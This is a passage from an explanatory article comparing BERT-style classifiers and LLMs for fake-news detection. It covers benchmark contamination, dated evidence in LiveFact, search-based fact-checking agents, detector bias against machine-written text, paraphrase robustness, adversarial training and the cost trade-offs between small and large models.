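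The model may also have been trained on the dataset, including the labels. LIAR and FakeNewsNet are public, and PolitiFact's verdicts are on its website. Buchholz raises this problem for GPT-3.5, whose training data ran to September 2021, about five years after most of LIAR's statements. Its poor score shows that a model can't necessarily reproduce verdicts that were available during its training. Buchholz also notes that GPT-3.5 often disagreed with PolitiFact's grade, as it did on the Sanders claim.

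An LLM's stored knowledge probably helps it more with widely covered stories. *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (2024) reports that LLMs had trouble detecting fake local news, which fits because fewer web pages cover local events.

To measure how much contamination could raise a score, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LiveFact*, fine-tuned three LLMs on training data that included their benchmark's claims and answers. The accuracy of one, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, rose from 77.0% to 99.9%. When they replaced the names in the claims and evidence with invented ones, the contaminated model's accuracy fell to 84.8% and the original model's to 71.4%.

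The contaminated model's larger drop suggests that it had memorised names. But it still scored 13 points higher than the original model on the altered claims, so swapping names removed only part of its advantage. The researchers also report that swapping names changed 1.5% of the original model's predictions. That figure can't be right, because the model's accuracy fell by more than 1.5 points, which would require more than 1.5% of its predictions to change.

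### News as it unfolds

LiveFact avoids most contamination by using new events every month. Its first edition covers 737 events from November 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 4,392 claims about these events, and the researchers checked them. About a third of the claims are real, a third fake and a third ambiguous. A claim is ambiguous if the available reports neither confirm nor contradict it.

The LLMs judge each claim using evidence from three dates: three days before the event made headlines, the day itself, and three days after. The correct answer can change from one date to the next. For example, a true claim about an election result should count as ambiguous before the election. The table shows accuracy in per cent for six of the 18 models, measured against what the evidence supported on each date.

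| Model | Three days before | Same day | Three days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 66.7 | 79.5 | 82.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.2 | 78.9 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.4 | 78.5 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7 | 76.3 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 73.0 | 74.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 78.7 | 50.2 | 50.1 |
| Always "ambiguous" | 84.2 | 36.4 | 33.9 |

After three days, the best models chose the right one of three possible answers about four times in five. Qwen3 and gpt-oss, whose parameters anyone can download, did as well as OpenAI's commercial models. Xu and colleagues retested eight models on December's news and got similar results. OpenAI and others have since released much stronger models.

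Before the events, none of the 18 models was more accurate than a program that always answers "ambiguous", although Xu and colleagues praise some of them for recognising how little evidence there was. The small Llama model's 78.7% seems to come mostly from overusing that answer, since it was right only half the time once evidence was available. GPT-5.2 showed some ability to pick out the few claims that could already be settled, with a macro F1 of 0.64 before the events, compared with 0.30 for always answering "ambiguous".

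On the day of the event, GPT-5.2 labelled 1,157 of 1,390 fake claims as fake and only three as real. It called 147 ambiguous and gave no answer to the other 83, which the researchers attribute to safety filters. Some of the "ambiguous" answers may be reasonable. One of the fake claims cites a leaked bulletin showing that stranded Chinese astronauts had used over 65% of their emergency oxygen. The model that wrote the claim invented the bulletin, but news reports would be unlikely to disprove it.

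LiveFact has no BERT baseline. The text-only classifiers in the earlier sections would need changes to do its task, because they take only the claim as input, whereas the LLMs also received background information and news headlines.

### Adding a search engine

A system with access to evidence can fact-check a claim by looking for reports that support or contradict it, instead of only classifying the text. This helps most with short claims, whose text is often not enough for a verdict.

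*Agentic Multi-Persona Framework for Evidence-Aware Fake News Detection* (Bukke, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system for text and images. An LLM condenses the article into a short claim, and the system searches the web for it. The system scores each result by how closely its words and meaning match the claim, how reliable its website is, and whether its date is close to those of the other results. LLM agents playing roles such as a journalist and a scientist then ask questions about the best evidence. Finally, a small classifier learns from the LLM's labels and reasoning, so the last step needs less computation.

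The website ratings come from Media Bias/Fact Check, which is also the source of the NELA labels. The publisher therefore matters again, but here it affects how reliable a piece of evidence is rated rather than directly determining whether the article is classed as fake.

*Large Language Model Agent for Fake News Detection* (2024) presents FactAgent, in which an LLM follows a series of checks designed by experts. FactAgent needs no labelled training data, and the researchers found that the design of the checks was critical.

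Search can also inflate scores on old datasets, because a system that looks up a statement from LIAR may find the PolitiFact article that supplied the label. Researchers can prevent this by excluding pages published after the claim, as LiveFact does with its dated evidence. A deployed system should find any existing fact-check, but a test that allows this mostly measures how well the system searches.

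### Machine-written doesn't mean false

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 real articles by journalists, 500 fake articles by people and 500 fake articles by an LLM. A classifier can classify a quarter of the articles correctly only by learning to recognise the LLM's style. If a newspaper later uses the same LLM to edit a true report, the classifier may label it fake. This is the same kind of shortcut as recognising Reuters, but it relies on signs of the writing tool instead of the publisher.

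Schuster and colleagues made a related argument in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2020). People may write differently when they intend to deceive, but a language model's style stays much the same whether its text is true or false. Style can therefore help show that a machine wrote an article, but not whether the machine was used to do harm.

In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023), Su and colleagues found that existing detectors tended to flag LLM-written text as fake whether or not it was true, and did much worse on real news after an LLM had paraphrased it. The detectors were also more likely to accept fake news written by humans. Su and colleagues reduced the bias by adding LLM-paraphrased real news to the training data, so that an LLM's style no longer predicted the "fake" label.

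As journalists and ordinary users rely more on LLMs for editing and translation, a detector that treats machine style as evidence of falsehood would produce more false alarms every year, even if the amount of fake news didn't change.

### The effect of paraphrasing

Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, measured how paraphrasing affects 17 detectors. They used three language models to reword both the real and the fake texts. The table shows F1 scores (in per cent) for five of the detectors on a COVID-19 dataset of about 10,500 items.

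| Detector | Original | GPT | Llama | Pegasus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, TF-IDF | 92.1 | 90.8 | 89.6 | 86.4 |
| CNN | 92.0 | 90.3 | 88.7 | 85.2 |
| LSTM | 92.4 | 90.6 | 89.5 | 86.8 |
| BERT | 93.0 | 92.2 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
| Llama | 93.9 | 91.8 | 92.7 | 87.9 |

Every detector did worse on paraphrased text. BERT lost almost as much as the others, so its context-dependent word vectors gave little extra protection. When Pegasus did the paraphrasing, an older and smaller model than the other two paraphrasers, BERT lost 5.3 points, the LSTM 5.6, the SVM 5.7 and the CNN 6.8.

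These drops are much smaller than those in the worst-case test by Wan and colleagues because Das and Dodge paraphrased real and fake news in the same way. The paraphrasing removed some useful clues without adding misleading ones.

Paraphrasing had an inconsistent effect on classification into LIAR's six grades. With GPT's paraphrases, BERT's F1 rose from 23.2% to 25.1%, while the LSTM's fell from 25.8% to 22.9%. All of these scores are so low that paraphrasing had little room to reduce them.

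Das and Dodge also found that some paraphrases changed the sentiment of the original, even when an automatic measure rated the two texts as very similar. This is a problem for the whole experiment because a paraphrase that changes the meaning can also change whether a statement is true. For example, "Officials doubt that the vaccine causes infertility" might be accurate, but a paraphrase that drops the doubt would be false and still be labeled "real". Some of the detectors' apparent errors may therefore be correct classifications.

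### Articles that mix true and false content

Articles that mix true and false information were already hard for the classifiers that Potthast and colleagues tested in 2017. In *Many Ways to Be Fake*, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 6,798 LLM-written fake articles to see whether newer LLMs detect them better. They started from claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined. Some articles build a story around a false claim, while others alter details of a true one.

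The table shows the percentage of fake articles that each model detected in the half of the benchmark where an LLM had revised each article in sequence.

| Model | Story built on a false claim | True claim with small changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.2 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 86.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 87.6 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 91.7 | 55.2 |
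| Gemini 3 Flash, medium reasoning | 94.7 | 66.0 |

"Reasoning" here means the model works through the problem in writing before it answers. Reasoning improved Gemini's detection of all six types of fake article in this half of the benchmark. GPT-5.1 improved on three types and got worse on the other three, so the general claim that reasoning improves detection isn't well supported.

These scores are hard to interpret because the benchmark contains no real articles, so a program that called everything fake would score 100%. GPT-4o scored 1.6% because it accepted nearly every article as real, and the newer models may have done better partly because they are more likely to call any article fake. Checking this would require running the same models on real articles of similar length and style and counting how many they wrongly call fake.

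Comparing the columns is more useful, because a model that simply flagged more articles, without telling them apart, would flag both types about equally often. Gemini's detection rate was 29 points lower for the subtly altered stories, which suggests it was responding to the amount of false content. A small change to a date or a number is hard to detect without looking it up, however good the model is at reasoning. Wang and colleagues gave the detectors no search results, and they tested only LLMs, so we don't know how a fine-tuned BERT would compare.

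### Training on the hardest version of each article

*MANTIS* tests fake news detectors on rewritten articles and presents a defence against such rewriting. GPT-5-mini changed each article's style, emotional tone or way of addressing readers while keeping its claims. For the test, the researchers made fake articles sound more credible and real ones more sensational. Two annotators checked 60 rewritten articles and agreed that 58 had kept their factual claims.

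Prompted LLMs were very sensitive to presentation. On PolitiFact, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters fell from 80.0% to 58.9% in the worst of the three conditions, while BERT's fell only from 87.0% to 81.8%. Without labelled examples, the LLM apparently tended to classify news as real when its tone was credible.

The defence uses six rewritten versions of every training article. At each step, the system finds the version on which the detector currently has the highest loss, then trains on that version and the original together:

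L = λ × loss on the original + (1 − λ) × loss on the hardest version

If the detector gives the correct label a probability of 90% for the original article and 30% for the hardest rewritten version, the losses are 0.11 and 1.20. With λ = 0.714, the value used for GossipCop, the combined loss is about 0.42, and most of it comes from the rewritten version. Training therefore concentrates on the kind of presentation that misleads the detector about that article.

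The table shows the results on GossipCop. The last column gives the share of correct predictions that became wrong after at least one of the three kinds of rewriting.

| Model and training | Macro F1, original articles (%) | Overturned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned on originals | 74.8 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, zero-shot | 53.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned on originals | 77.7 | 9.1 |
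| Llama 3.1, originals and random versions | 76.9 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1, originals and hardest versions | 78.6 | 5.1 |

Fine-tuning Llama without any rewritten articles produced about two thirds of the improvement over BERT. Adding random rewrites made almost no difference on GossipCop, but adding the hardest ones cut the share of overturned predictions by nearly half. DeepSeek's low share of overturned predictions is misleading, because a model that gives most articles the same label will rarely change its answer.

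The defence worked less well on unfamiliar styles. The same GPT-5-mini instructions produced both the training and the test versions, so the detector had been trained on changes very similar to those in the test. On four sets of rewritten PolitiFact articles from an earlier study, its accuracy was between 82% and 89%, compared with 94% on the originals. After training on English GossipCop articles, it was only 61% accurate on Chinese news, where guessing would score 50%.

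### Where a small model is still the better choice

Small models are much faster and cheaper. The table shows what Lee and colleagues measured on their Reddit comments.

| Model | Seconds per comment | GPU memory | API cost per 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.004 | 0.8 GB | – |
| RoBERTa | 0.007 | 1.5 GB | – |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.20 | 20 GB | – |
| Gemini Flash Lite 2.5 | 11.8 | – | $0.18 |
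| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5 | – | $1.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.0 | – | $3.11 |

The times for the commercial models include network delays, and users can send many requests at once. The costs cover two classifications of each comment, one for each set of labels, so classifying each comment once would cost about half as much. At that price, a million comments would cost around $1,550 with Sonnet. RoBERTa could process them in about two hours on one GPU.

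A small model also suits private messages or unpublished reports, because an organisation can run it on its own computers. A downloadable LLM offers the same privacy but needs a larger GPU. Any model run locally also stays the same until its owner replaces it, while a company can change or withdraw a commercial model. Commercial models may also refuse to answer, as Sonnet did for five of the 900 Reddit comments.

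The accuracy of a small model depends on how closely its labelled training data match the text it will later classify. A health agency that monitors posts about one disease might label a few thousand of them and fine-tune RoBERTa, but it would have to keep labelling new posts to notice when the subject or style changes. For breaking news on any topic, no suitable labels exist yet, so an LLM with access to current evidence is a better choice.

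An organisation can also use both. If RoBERTa flagged 5% of a million comments, sending only those to Sonnet would cut the cost of a single pass from $1,550 to about $80, excluding web searches. The LLM could then correct some false alarms, but it would not receive the fake items that RoBERTa missed. The organisation would therefore want to set a low threshold for flagging and regularly check a random sample of the comments that RoBERTa did not flag.
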